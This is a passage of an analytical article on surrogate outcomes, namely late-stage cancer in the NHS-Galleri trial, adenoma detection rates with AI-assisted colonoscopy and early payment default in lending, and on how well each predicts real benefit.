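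Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, calls the stage IV reduction "clinically meaningful" because for many cancers the outlook at stage IV is so much worse. That is true for patients, but two earlier trials show that screening can reduce stage IV cancer much more than it reduces deaths. In a British trial of ovarian screening with more than 200,000 women, stage IV cancer fell by 25%, stages III and IV together by 10%, and deaths by 4% (with an interval from a 17% fall to a 10% rise). In Minnesota, testing stools for blood every two years reduced bowel cancers with distant spread by 38%, but deaths by only 4%. However, Dai and colleagues found that for bowel cancer, stage IV alone predicted deaths better than stages III and IV together (an R² of 0.93 compared with 0.75). The evidence doesn't favour either count clearly enough to justify switching to stage IV alone after the planned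 count of stages III and IV together has failed.

The investigators had also said in advance how they would interpret a negative result. Sasieni and colleagues, including Swanton, wrote in 2025 that the clinical benefit of annual Galleri screening would be modest at best if participants kept up their annual tests and late-stage cancer did not fall. That interpretation deserves more weight than one written after the results were known.

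Still, the failure does not prove that the test saves no lives. In the critics' own figures, drawn from IARC's data, four of the nine trials that reduced deaths had shown no significant fall in late-stage cancer. Doubts about this surrogate are therefore a reason for caution about bad results as well as good ones.

### When the deaths will be known

The researchers will analyse stage again with another twelve months of data. If Kumar is right, late-stage cancers in the control group should catch up. The tested group's surplus of cancers of all types should also shrink from the 237 reported by the ASCO Post (3,637 against 3,400 in the control group). Any remaining surplus could be overdiagnosis, as could the extra cancers in the Swedish AI trial.

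NHS-Galleri can examine this more directly than the Swedish trial can because it stored participants' blood. Four years after the last person joined, the researchers plan to test the first samples of everyone in the control group who has since been diagnosed with cancer. They can then compare how many diagnosed cancers in each group were detectable by the test at the start. If the number in the control group stays lower, the test is finding some cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

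The researchers will count deaths in a similar way. The laboratory will test stored samples from people in the control group who died of cancer, and the researchers will compare only deaths among people with a positive sample. People with negative results never learned which group they were in, so the test could not have affected their chances of survival. Leaving them out removes many deaths that would otherwise hide a difference between the groups. The last participant joined in July 2022, and the analysis is due once everyone has had at least five years of follow-up, so no earlier than July 2027. Sasieni and colleagues expected to report it two years after the stage results, or around 2028.

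Evaluators of other algorithms could also have the algorithm score every case in a control group, keep the scores hidden, and later follow up only the cases where its advice would have changed what happened. The difference may still be hard to detect. Before the stage results came in, Gogebakan and colleagues estimated that the trial would show 6% to 9% fewer cancer deaths after five years.

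## Polyps found with AI during colonoscopy as a stand-in for cancers prevented

Tumour size and stage describe existing cancers, but colonoscopy can also prevent cancer, because bowel cancer usually starts as an adenoma, a type of polyp that a doctor can remove during the examination. Most adenomas never become cancers, and those that do take years. Evaluators of polyp-detecting AI therefore count the adenomas that doctors find with it and infer how many cancers removing them will prevent. Adenoma detection has been a good surrogate, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from doctors working without AI.

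### From a box on the screen to the pathologist's report

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. Detection software analyses the video frame by frame and marks anything that looks like a polyp, as D'Aquila, Linhares and colleagues explain in *Computer-assisted detection of colorectal polyps*. In a randomized trial in Taiwan, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, which sounds an alert and draws a blue box around the suspected polyp on a second monitor (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*).

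The endoscopist then takes a closer look. If the box marks a false alarm, such as leftover stool, the endoscopist ignores it. If the spot is a polyp, the endoscopist usually removes it and sends it to a pathologist, who examines it under a microscope to determine whether it is an adenoma, a harmless growth or already a cancer. The pathologists in the Taiwanese trial did not know which patients had been examined with AI.

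When an endoscopist dismisses a box drawn by the software, there is no tissue to examine, so nobody learns whether the dismissal was right. The same is true of rejected alerts in German mammography. Trials compare endoscopists who have the software with endoscopists who don't. None has a group in which the AI works alone, because the software cannot steer the camera, so none can count the errors that review prevents.

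### Doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients with later cancer

The usual measure in these trials is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of an endoscopist's colonoscopies that detect at least one adenoma confirmed by a pathologist. A patient with a single 3 mm adenoma counts as much as a patient with five large ones.

The classic evidence for ADR involved no AI. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, studied 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors at a Californian health organisation. They looked for bowel cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after the examination and found 712. The doctors' rates varied enormously, from 7.4% to 52.5%, and their patients' risks varied with them:

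| Doctor's ADR | Later cancers per 10,000 person-years | Adjusted risk relative to the lowest group (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% to 19.1% | 9.8 | 1 |
| 19.1% to 23.9% | 8.6 | 0.93 (0.70 to 1.23) |
| 23.9% to 28.4% | 8.0 | 0.85 (0.68 to 1.06) |
| 28.4% to 33.5% | 7.0 | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.91) |
| 33.5% to 52.5% | 4.8 | 0.52 (0.39 to 0.69) |

Each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) was associated with a 3% lower risk of later cancer and a 5% lower risk of dying from such a cancer. This compares doctors, not individual patients or trials.

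Dutch researchers have since followed patients for longer. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes an analysis, presented in 2026, of 420,356 colonoscopies by 521 endoscopists. All the patients had colonoscopies after a screening test found blood in their stool. Adenomas are common in such people, so the median ADR was 61.3%, far above the Californian rates. More than four years after the examination, patients of endoscopists outside the top ADR group had roughly two to three times the cancer risk of patients of endoscopists in the top group. This suggests that many cancers this late come from polyps the endoscopist missed, rather than from new polyps as doctors have often assumed.

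The late result covers 188,730 patients whose endoscopists had told them to return to screening after ten years, but only 138 of them had a late cancer. The risk ratios for the four lower ADR groups, starting with the lowest, were 3.30, 2.52, 3.16 and 2.78, so risk did not fall steadily as ADR rose. If the five groups were of equal size, the top group would have had only about 11 cancers, so the exact ratios are very uncertain. But an earlier Dutch analysis of 116,360 colonoscopies also linked higher ADR to lower cancer risk. According to ACP's *Adenoma detection rate after positive FIT associated with interval cancer risk* (2022), it predicted about 2 cancers per 1,000 patients within five years when the endoscopist's ADR was 70%, and more than 4.5 when it was 55%.

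### What happens when a doctor's rate rises

None of this establishes that raising a given doctor's ADR would protect that doctor's patients. Two studies without AI come closer to the question.

Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of a scalable training program on the quality of colonoscopy performance*, gave 86 endoscopists a 30-minute online course on habits that interfere with finding adenomas. Their average ADR rose by about three percentage points in the following quarter. Each point a doctor gained was associated with a 4% lower risk of later cancer among that doctor's patients, close to the 3% in the older study. Because all 86 took the course, the study compared doctors who improved a lot with those who improved little. The first group may also have been more conscientious in other ways.

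Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2025), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, followed 485,615 patients of 789 Polish doctors. Among doctors who started with an adenoma detection rate (ADR) below 26%, patients of those who improved had 31.8 later cancers per 100,000 person-years, compared with 40.7 for patients of those who did not. Among doctors who started above 26%, the figures were 23.4 and 22.5, so improvement made no visible difference. The confidence interval for doctors who started above 26% allows for a fall of more than a quarter, so the study does not prove that improvement stops helping at that point. Still, most AI trials took place where ADRs were already above 26%, so a rise in ADR in those trials may not mean fewer cancers.

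### What AI adds

AI does raise ADR. The Hospitalist (2025) reports a pooled analysis of 41 randomized trials with more than 32,000 patients, in which ADR was 44.8% with AI and 37.4% without. If each of those 7.4 points lowered the risk of later cancer by 3%, as in California, the risk with AI would be

0.97^7.4 ≈ 0.80

of the risk without it. That would mean a fifth fewer later cancers, which would be a very large benefit from a piece of software.

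The forecast depends on the extra adenomas found with AI being as informative as those that separate good endoscopists from bad ones, but the extra adenomas are mostly tiny. In the Taiwanese trial of 1,356 patients, endoscopists found 1.41 adenomas per colonoscopy with AI and 1.20 without. Polyps of 5 mm or less account for 0.16 of the 0.21 difference. AI did not significantly increase detection of adenomas of 6 mm or more, or of advanced adenomas, which are large or look worrying under the microscope (0.26 per colonoscopy with AI, 0.24 without). ADR was 58.5% with AI and 53.3% without, just short of a significant increase.

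The review *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Endoscopic Adenoma and Cancer Detection* (2026) also describes the gains across randomized trials as mostly in polyps of 5 mm or less. Detection of advanced adenomas or sessile serrated lesions, flat polyps that can also become cancers, did rise by 2 points in the 41 pooled trials, but the interval ran from 0 to 4 points. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the pooled analysis, said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025), "Right now, AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions."

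Some evidence suggests that novices gain more from AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that seven inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and in 39.5% while they used it. The improvement did not clearly last after the AI was removed. The share was then 36.3%, and when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, there was almost no difference from the period before AI.

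The largest randomized comparison took place at the United States Veterans Health Administration. The GI & Hepatology News article *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 others. Endoscopists improved whether their previous rates had been low or high. The facilities with AI did not find significantly more cancers or sessile serrated lesions, and the researchers had no data on polyp size.

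### ADR as a measure of care

Patients of doctors with a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) get less cancer, possibly because removing any adenoma removes a small chance of cancer. If so, it does not matter who or what spotted the adenoma. Another possibility is that ADR reflects how carefully a doctor examines the bowel. A careful doctor looks behind folds, washes away debris and takes time, and so finds more adenomas of every size, as well as flat lesions and early cancers. In that case, the tiny adenomas are mainly a sign of careful work, and the protection comes from finding the larger adenomas, flat lesions and early cancers.

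Henry and East (2026) make the second argument in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter to *Endoscopy*. Current AI helps endoscopists notice small adenomas in the camera's view, but it does not reveal polyps hidden from the camera behind folds. ADR could therefore rise without the inspection improving, and a doctor could use the software to meet an ADR target while examining patients as hastily as before.

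*Rethinking Post-colonoscopy Colorectal Cancer Risk* (2025), a Dutch study, compared patients' polyps and endoscopists' skill as predictors of cancer after colonoscopy. According to GI & Hepatology News' *Endoscopist skill found to predict short-term post-colonoscopy cancer*, patients with large, numerous or highly abnormal adenomas were no more likely than others to develop cancer within three years, but each extra point in the endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) was associated with a 6% lower risk. Polyps the endoscopist missed seem to have mattered more than those removed.

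Doctors with high ADRs also find more existing cancers. In *Association Between Adenoma Detection Rate and Prevalent Colorectal Cancer Detection Rate*, which covers more than 1.73 million American colonoscopies, the odds of finding a cancer were 27% to 50% higher in the higher-ADR groups. Removing tiny adenomas cannot explain this, because the cancers were already present at the colonoscopy. In the veterans' study, by contrast, AI raised ADR without a significant rise in cancers found, though a gain of five points might be too small to have a detectable effect on so rare a finding.

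AI also doesn't seem to make doctors spend longer looking. D'Aquila and colleagues describe a Chinese trial in which endoscopists with AI took half a minute longer to withdraw the camera, but the difference fell to about seven seconds after the researchers subtracted the time spent taking tissue.

One weakness of the argument is that large adenomas were once small. Removing a 4 mm adenoma today might prevent a cancer in fifteen years, too late for any of these studies to detect. Lui, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance findings in high-risk patients after baseline computer-assisted detection colonoscopy*, looked for an earlier sign of such a benefit. They compared 54 patients in Hong Kong whose first colonoscopy had used AI with 108 similar patients whose first had not. All had high-risk polyps at the first colonoscopy. At a second one, done without AI an average of a little over two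 years later, 6 of the 54 (11%) had an advanced adenoma, compared with 26 of the 108 (24%).

That is encouraging, but the study is small, uses old records and measures another surrogate. Its matching may also have favoured AI. The researchers paired patients who had similar numbers of adenomas found at the first examination. If AI finds a larger share of the adenomas present, a patient with three found using AI probably had fewer in total than one with three found without it. The first patient might therefore have had fewer adenomas later even without AI.

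### Did AI distract Japanese endoscopists from cancers?

Henry and East also claim that AI may cause endoscopists to overlook serious disease. Their evidence comes from *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, in which Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) investigated a different question, whether doctors who get used to AI become worse without it. Another study had raised that concern when it found that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using the software.

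Okumura's team worked at a single centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, but not at random. Of 18,962 patients, 5,717 were eligible, and the researchers matched 4,712 of them into two groups of 2,356 with similar characteristics. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. The researchers found no decline in detection when these doctors worked without AI.

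Henry and East noticed in a supplementary table that detection rates were higher without AI for adenomas of 6 to 9 mm, adenomas of 10 mm or more, adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal cells) and invasive cancers. They suggest that the software draws endoscopists' attention away from dangerous polyps and towards trivial ones. They consider chance an unlikely explanation because the differences are all in the same direction and have very low P values.

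The Japanese team's answer, *Reply to Henry and East*, gives the numbers of high-grade adenomas and cancers, and these make the table look less alarming:

| | Number with AI | Number without AI | Published rates, with and without AI | Rates per patient, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancers | 16 | 31 | 0.7% and 1.8% | 0.7% and 1.3% |
| High-grade adenomas | 72 | 79 | 3.0% and 4.6% | 3.1% and 3.4% |

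The published rates are probably shares of all the lesions found, since they fit totals of roughly 2,400 with AI and 1,700 without. They cannot be shares of patients, because 31 out of 2,356 is 1.3%, not 1.8%. If they are shares of lesions, AI lowers the rate of serious lesions by adding tiny ones to the total, even when the number of serious lesions stays the same. The same effect may well explain some of the difference in adenomas of 6 mm or more.

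Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears, with a ratio of 0.91 (rough 95% interval 0.66 to 1.25). The difference in cancers shrinks but remains, with a ratio of 0.52 (rough interval 0.28 to 0.94) and a P value of about 0.03 if each cancer is counted as one patient. This is much weaker evidence than the P value of 0.001 in the letter, especially since the comparison was one of many in a study that was not designed to make it.

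Distraction is also a poor explanation for a gap of this size. If both groups had the same number of cancers to find, endoscopists with AI would have had to miss about half of theirs. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, which is hard to overlook. In the Californian data, where some doctors had very low ADRs, only 8% of all bowel cancers were found six months or more after a colonoscopy. According to the reply, the gap is mainly due to unmeasured differences between the patients, which is much more plausible. Low P values don't rule out that kind of error in a study without random assignment.

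The reply adds that the overall detection rate for advanced lesions was similar, at 4.1% with AI and 4.7% without (P = 0.39). An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the study team included developers of the AI system, so an independent check would be welcome. Following the patients would provide one, because if endoscopists with AI did miss 15 cancers of about 20 mm, most of those patients should have been diagnosed within a few years. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether AI reduces cancer after colonoscopy.

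### Half as many cancers in the AI era

One study does seem to show such a reduction. Butt, Karna and colleagues presented it in May 2026 (summarised in HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, 2026). They used TriNetX, a network of electronic health records, to compare Americans who had a colonoscopy in 2015–2019 with similar patients who had one in 2022–2025, with more than 1.5 million in each group. Between 6 and 36 months after the examination, 0.21% of the earlier group and 0.11% of the later group were diagnosed with bowel cancer, a fall of 47%.

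The study compares two periods rather than colonoscopies with and without AI, and many patients in the later period will have had an ordinary colonoscopy. Butt told GI & Hepatology News, in *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection*, that the data show "a temporal association, and not causation," and that quality programmes, awareness of ADR targets and follow-up guidelines were also changing in those years.

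The adenoma figures also give reason for doubt. The records show an adenoma in 1.8% of the earlier patients and 3.6% of the later ones. Endoscopists in the pooled trials found adenomas in 37% of patients without AI, and those at the veterans' hospitals found them in about half. The records evidently miss the great majority of adenomas, so better record-keeping could easily explain the doubling. In the randomized trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by only about a fifth.

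The size of the effect is also suspicious. At 3% per point, ADR would have to rise by about 21 percentage points to reduce later cancers by 47%, and no large trial of AI has produced a rise close to that.

Incomplete follow-up could account for most of the fall. A patient examined in June 2025 will not reach 36 months until June 2028, two years after the results came out. Suppose that the later group's colonoscopies were spread evenly over 2022–2025 and that the records ran to the end of 2025. The average patient would then have been under observation for only 17 of the 30 months in which a cancer could count. If the true risk had not changed at all and cancers appeared at a steady pace, the study would have recorded

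0.21% × 17/30 ≈ 0.12%,

almost exactly the figure for the AI era. Butt and colleagues could have avoided this by including only patients with a full three years of records or by adjusting for the time each patient was observed. The published summaries mention neither. They also give a slightly larger group for the long-term results than for the 30-day results, which would be odd if the researchers had left out everyone with short follow-up. Until they report how they handled this, the 47% is very weak evidence that AI prevents cancer.

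### Two panels, one set of trials

The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) reviewed the trials in 2025 and made no recommendation for or against AI in colonoscopy. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls the adenoma detection rate (ADR) "an important surrogate outcome" but rates the certainty of the evidence on cancer and cancer deaths as very low.

The panel used a simulation to estimate how finding more adenomas would affect cancers. The Hospitalist reports its estimates for every 10,000 people examined with AI as 11 fewer bowel cancers, two fewer deaths from bowel cancer and 635 more follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 extra colonoscopies for each cancer prevented. The simulation had to assume how detection affects cancer, so its estimate of cancers prevented is not evidence that the surrogate works. There is stronger evidence for the additional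 follow-up. In the Taiwanese trial, 10.4% of patients examined with AI qualified under American guidelines for a repeat examination in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of those examined without it, mostly because of small adenomas.

A second panel, convened by *The BMJ*, used the same trials and simulation but reached a different conclusion. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) weakly recommends against routine use, because the effect on cancer is small and uncertain while the burden of extra colonoscopies is likely. Larry Kim, then the AGA's president-elect, told GI & Hepatology News that such a disagreement is reasonable when the evidence is uncertain and the panels have different priorities.

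The Veterans Health Administration, by contrast, bought AI devices for all its facilities, based on the higher ADR and a survey in which nearly 78% of endoscopists said they liked the technology. Its study could still yield better evidence than any before-and-after comparison, because the facilities that got the devices first were chosen at random. Researchers could count the cancers that develop among the 35,399 patients examined at those facilities and the 75,415 examined elsewhere. At the Californian rate, if AI made no difference, about 136 cancers would occur in the first group over five years and 290 in the second. With those numbers, the smallest fall the study could reliably detect is about 25%, or somewhat more once the analysis allows for differences between hospitals. The expected fall is about 14% if an increase in ADR from AI protects patients as well as one from more careful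 examination, so the study could miss it.

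## Early payment default as a stand-in for a bad loan

Lenders can check a decision much sooner than cancer screening programmes can, because a borrower owes the first instalment within weeks. Lenders call missing that instalment a first-payment default. An early payment default is serious delinquency soon after the loan begins, but definitions vary. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US housing department (HUD), insures lenders against losses on mortgages. HUD's *Financial Status of the FHA Mutual Mortgage Insurance Fund FY 2025* uses the share of borrowers who miss at least three of their first six payments. *Juvenile Delinquent Mortgages* (Haughwout, Peach and Tracy, 2008), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, counts loans that are at least 90 days late within a year.

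The one-year period is based on the warranties that lenders often gave investors, which lasted about that long. The industry expected any serious fault in underwriting, the checking of an application before approval, to show by then. HUD similarly reasons that such early defaults reflect poor underwriting, not economic changes later in the loan. A lender can apply this reasoning to both an automated approval and the person who checked it. One British lender has judged its loan examiners on short-run default.

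The algorithms often learn to predict default over short periods too. *Predicting Consumer Default* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2019) explains that standard American credit scores rank people by their chance of falling 90 days behind on a debt within two years. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) describes a model for the Danish lender Nykredit that predicts default within 12 months, to align with bank capital rules. Early default therefore tests these algorithms on roughly what they were built to predict, but it can't show whether a reviewer was right to refuse a loan because of a risk four years away.

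The main studies of early default cover loans in general and do not compare an algorithm alone with an algorithm plus human review. They therefore provide evidence about early default as a surrogate, but not about the effect of human review.

### Faults that show early and faults that do not

Some loans have faults on the day the lender pays out. An applicant who invented a salary may be unable to afford the instalments, and one who used a stolen identity may not intend to pay at all. A careful reviewer could have caught either problem, and both can lead to default within months.

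Other loans fail because of a later event, such as a job loss, a fall in house prices or a jump in the monthly payment. Many of the risky American mortgages of the 2000s had a low introductory rate, and Haughwout and colleagues note that borrowers often defaulted well before the rate first changed. First-year default therefore can't show whether borrowers who didn't default that year could afford the higher payments that followed.

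Reviewers judged by this measure also gain little from turning away overstretched borrowers. In the same study, subprime borrowers (usually those with weaker credit histories) whose debt payments took more than half their income had an early default rate only 1.3 percentage points above that of borrowers who spent less than 40% on debt. The researchers suggest that a high debt burden may matter less in the first year because a financial shock has had less time to occur.

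Most car-loan defaults may also come too late for early payment default to capture. *Louisiana Leads the U.S. in Auto Loan Defaults, According to New Data*, from the car website Guessing Headlights and so not a strong source, reports that the average default comes 42 months into a loan that typically runs for 69. The average doesn't show what share of defaults came in the first year, but it suggests that a six-month or twelve-month window misses many of them.

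### How many early defaulters stay in default

A borrower who falls far behind seldom recovers. *A Markov Chain approach to determine the optimal performance period* (Choy and Ma, 2011), a paper on building credit scorecards, states that accounts reaching 120 days late in their first year have a more than 40% chance of default in the next year. This is weak evidence, because the figure comes from an example chart with no description of the data, and the paper's two preceding charts are simulated.

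The paper's table of real accounts is more useful. It shows that 66% of accounts 90 days late were 120 days late a month later, when the lender wrote them off, and that 33% of accounts 30 days late were further behind a month later. If these monthly rates stayed constant, the lender would eventually write off about 92% of accounts at 90 days and 60% of those at 30 days. The table leaves out customers who had never been late, so the rates may not apply to all of a lender's accounts.

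Albanesi and Vamossy followed a much larger sample, one million American households between 2004 and 2015. Of people who were at least 90 days late on some debt, 93% were in default at some point in the next two years, compared with 22% of the others. This association is strong at the individual level, but partly because someone who stays behind on the same debt is counted as in default again. The figures also describe people across all their debts, not new loans.

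Being in default at the start is a strong signal, but it misses most later defaults. In the sample, 34% were in default at some point in the two years. That is consistent with about 16% having been in default at the start, and those people would account for only 45% of the later defaults.

Counting defaults too soon causes a similar error for whole groups of loans. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) used 4.2 million mortgages to test models that treated every loan that had not yet defaulted as good. For loans made in the six most recent years, the models underestimated defaults over up to seven years by a median of 59% to 66%. The usual remedy is to scale up a young group's defaults by how much older groups' defaults grew after the same age. Such corrections cut the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18% to 42% during the housing crisis of 2006–2012,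 when the past was a poor guide to how many defaults were still to come.

### When the lender can postpone the default

Whether a borrower counts as an early defaulter also depends on what the lender does after the first missed payment. In late 2025, for example, the share of American car loans at least 60 days late reached 1.68%, the highest since 2008. *Do Recent Auto Loan Delinquency Rates Overstate Borrower Distress?* (Cheney, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that the flow of newly delinquent loans had been fairly stable, and that the share rose mainly because loans were staying delinquent longer before the lender wrote them off or repossessed the car.

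One possible reason is that lenders now grant more extensions, which move one or more payments to the end of the loan. About 3.5% of subprime car loans in one set of securities received an extension in 2025, roughly a percentage point more than three years earlier. An extension can return a loan to good standing for a while, but many borrowers may then fall behind again.

Early payment default counts each loan once, so old delinquencies don't pile up in the measure. But an extension in the third month can keep a struggling borrower from reaching 90 days late within the window. Two lenders with identical approvals could then report different early default rates, and a lender that became more generous with extensions would appear to have improved its underwriting. Choy and Ma warn that managers who want to report few losses may also manipulate write-offs.

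### Early default and false applications

The widely repeated claim that up to 70% of early payment defaults involve misrepresentation comes from BasePoint Analytics, a company that sold fraud-detection software to lenders. Mortgage Daily reports that BasePoint analysed more than 16,000 loans and linked seven in ten early defaults to a significant misrepresentation on the application. It also reports that loans with egregious misrepresentations were up to five times as likely to default within six months. BasePoint used these results to promote its product, so they need independent support.

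Research from the Federal Reserve finds a link between false applications and default. In *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance*, Elul, Payne and Tilson (2023) matched mortgages made between 2005 and 2017 to credit records to find borrowers who said they would live in the home they were buying but were probably investors. Lenders charge investors more because their loans are riskier. The researchers classified a borrower as fraudulent if, a year later, the borrower had not changed address and held more than one main mortgage.

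These borrowers defaulted at a 75% higher rate than similar investors who had told the truth. Default here means falling at least 60 days behind within two years. They received less than 4% of the mortgages but accounted for more than 11% of the money in default. Most defaults therefore did not involve this kind of fraud, though the study did not look for false incomes or inflated valuations.

Finding misrepresentation in a defaulted loan does not show that it caused the default. Elul and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Griffin and Maturana of mortgages in private securities. Nearly half the loans had at least one of three kinds of misreporting, and those loans had delinquency rates 50% higher than comparable ones. Suppose 1,000 loans contain misreporting and 1,000 comparable loans do not. If 100 of the loans without misreporting go bad, then 150 of the loans with it do. Misreporting is present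 in 150 of the 250 bad loans, or 60%. But 100 of those 150 would be expected to go bad even without misreporting, so the excess is only 50 loans, or 20% of the bad ones. A figure like BasePoint's could therefore be accurate and still be much higher than the share of defaults that better fraud checks would prevent.

Early default also reveals this kind of fraud much better when house prices are falling. While the home was worth more than the loan, fraudulent investors were about 3 percentage points more likely to default than declared ones. When the loan was at least 120% of the home's value, the gap was 12 points. Those who defaulted were also less likely to have used up their credit cards, which suggests that many could have kept paying but chose to stop. A reviewer who let false occupancy claims through in a rising market could have a clean default record for years.

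Elul and colleagues suggest that lenders or regulators might audit loans after they are made. Checking the addresses of a random sample of approved borrowers a year later would test the reviewer's work directly, without waiting for house prices to fall.

### First-year defaults before the housing crash

The New York Fed study tested whether early default mainly reflects underwriting. It used about 117,000 loans, a 1% random sample of risky American mortgages, called subprime and Alt-A, that investors had bought as part of mortgage securities. Subprime loans went mostly to people with poor credit histories, and Alt-A loans went to people with better histories who often did not document their income.

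In this sample, first-year default rose from 2.7% for loans made in 2003 to 10% for loans made in the first months of 2007. The researchers estimated how each feature of a loan and of the local economy was related to early default. They then asked what would have happened to each year's loans if house prices and unemployment had followed their 2003 course. The extra defaults that remained were the credit effect, and the rest of what the model could explain was the economic effect. These are the results for subprime loans:

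| Year of loan | Early default rate | Rise since 2003, in points | Due to credit | Due to economy | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.40% | | | | |
| 2005 | 6.60% | 3.20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 2.30 |
| 2006 | 11.26% | 7.86 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 4.47 |
| 2007 | 14.52% | 11.13 | 0.72 | 4.08 | 6.33 |

In 2006 and 2007, the economy affected early defaults far more than credit standards did, mostly through house prices. National house prices rose by nearly 14% in 2003 but fell by 4% in 2007. A homeowner who loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan if prices have risen, but the sale may not raise enough if they have fallen. According to the model, a 10% fall in local prices added 4.8 percentage points to the early default rate of subprime owner-occupiers, on top of its effect through the loan-to-value ratio. A one-point rise in local unemployment added only a quarter of a point.

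The division between credit and economic effects is open to dispute, however. By 2006, 30% of subprime borrowers had put no money of their own into the house. Such loans do little harm while house prices rise but a lot when they fall. Because the study measured the credit effect at 2003's price growth, it counted the damage from these loans in a falling market as economic. But guarding against a fall in prices is arguably part of underwriting. Haughwout and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2006 with ordinary price growth of 4.2% a year, and the credit effect barely changed, rising from 0.94 to 1.00, but this still assumed that prices were rising. Demyanyk and Van Hemert, whose study they discuss, mainly blamed declining credit standards, especially larger loans relative to the home's value.

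More than half of the rise remains unexplained in each year. Some of it could be due to bad underwriting that doesn't show up in the records. Subprime loans with limited documentation had an early default rate 3 percentage points higher than fully documented loans that looked equally safe, probably because some applicants overstated their finances.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, trained traditional and machine-learning models on American mortgages from one period and used them to predict default within two years on mortgages from another. Both kinds of model could be very inaccurate, including for loans made after the crash. They attribute this to changes in how borrowers' recorded characteristics relate to the events that trigger default. An algorithm's early default rate can therefore rise sharply even if the algorithm hasn't changed.

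### Judging the same team in 2003 and 2007

A team that checked subprime applications equally well in 2003 and 2007 would have seen early defaults rise from 34 to 145 per 1,000 loans. By the study's figures, the economy accounts for 41 of the additional 111 defaults and weaker credit for 7. A manager who looked only at the team's record would have blamed the team for the effects of the housing market.

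Comparing reviewed loans with unreviewed ones from the same months would largely solve this. Suppose the lender had randomly let some applications skip review, and that review prevented a fifth of early defaults in both years:

| Early defaults per 1,000 loans | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | 43 | 181 |
| With review | 34 | 145 |
| Prevented | 9 | 36 |

The team's default rate more than quadrupled, but so did the number of early defaults it prevented. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the lender would need about 8,000 loans in each group in 2003 and about 1,600 in 2007.

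Yin and colleagues argue that loans made at the same time and observed at the same age are equally exposed to anything common to that year's lending, so comparing two groups of these loans cancels out its effect. They use this to isolate local shocks, such as a fall in one state's house prices. To judge human review this way, the two groups must face the same local shocks and contain similar applicants. Random assignment ensures this on average. Without it, the comparison could make good reviewers look harmful, because lenders tend to send them the most doubtful applications.

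FHA loans from around the start of the pandemic show how much a comparison within one year can help. HUD separates loans with three overlapping risks (a credit score below 640, a loan above 95% of the home's value and debt payments above 40% of income) from the rest:

| | Early default, 2019 loans | Early default, 2020 loans | Loss rate, 2019 loans | Loss rate, 2020 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three risks | 1.81% | 7.70% | 3.70% | 3.76% |
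| Other loans | 0.62% | 3.71% | 1.58% | 1.54% |
| Ratio | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Among the other loans, early default rose sixfold between 2019 and 2020, but the loss rate hardly changed. HUD's view is that early default reflects underwriting and not the economy, but the pandemic is a much more likely cause of such a sudden rise. Many borrowers who missed payments then evidently recovered, though losses on these loans may still grow. Anyone comparing early default in the two years would have expected far heavier losses, but comparing the two groups within either year would have led to the correct conclusion that loans with all three risks lose at least twice as much.

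The comparison within a year was still imperfect. The gap in early default between the groups grew from 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points, while the gap in losses stayed at just over 2 points. The ratios were steadier, so a lender that compares reviewed and unreviewed loans in unusual times should look at both gaps and ratios.

### Loans that the reviewers stop

Refused applicants have no repayment record, so a low default rate among approved loans may only mean that reviewers refuse a lot of people. A lender can avoid this problem by counting outcomes per 1,000 applications in each randomly assigned group. Suppose the algorithm alone approves 800 of 1,000 applications, and 80 of those loans default. With review, the lender makes 740 loans, and 60 default. Review has prevented 20 defaults, but the lender has also made 40 fewer good loans (680 instead of 720). The lender can calculate these totals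 even though nobody can tell which refusals were mistakes.

Occasionally another lender funds a rejected loan, which shows whether the borrower defaults. According to Van Bramer's trade report *Early payment default rates double on kicked deals*, 5% of all American car loans in 2023 defaulted within six months, and the rate was about twice that for loans that one lender had rejected and another then funded. This suggests that the first lender tended to reject riskier borrowers, although the second lender's terms could have contributed to the higher rate.

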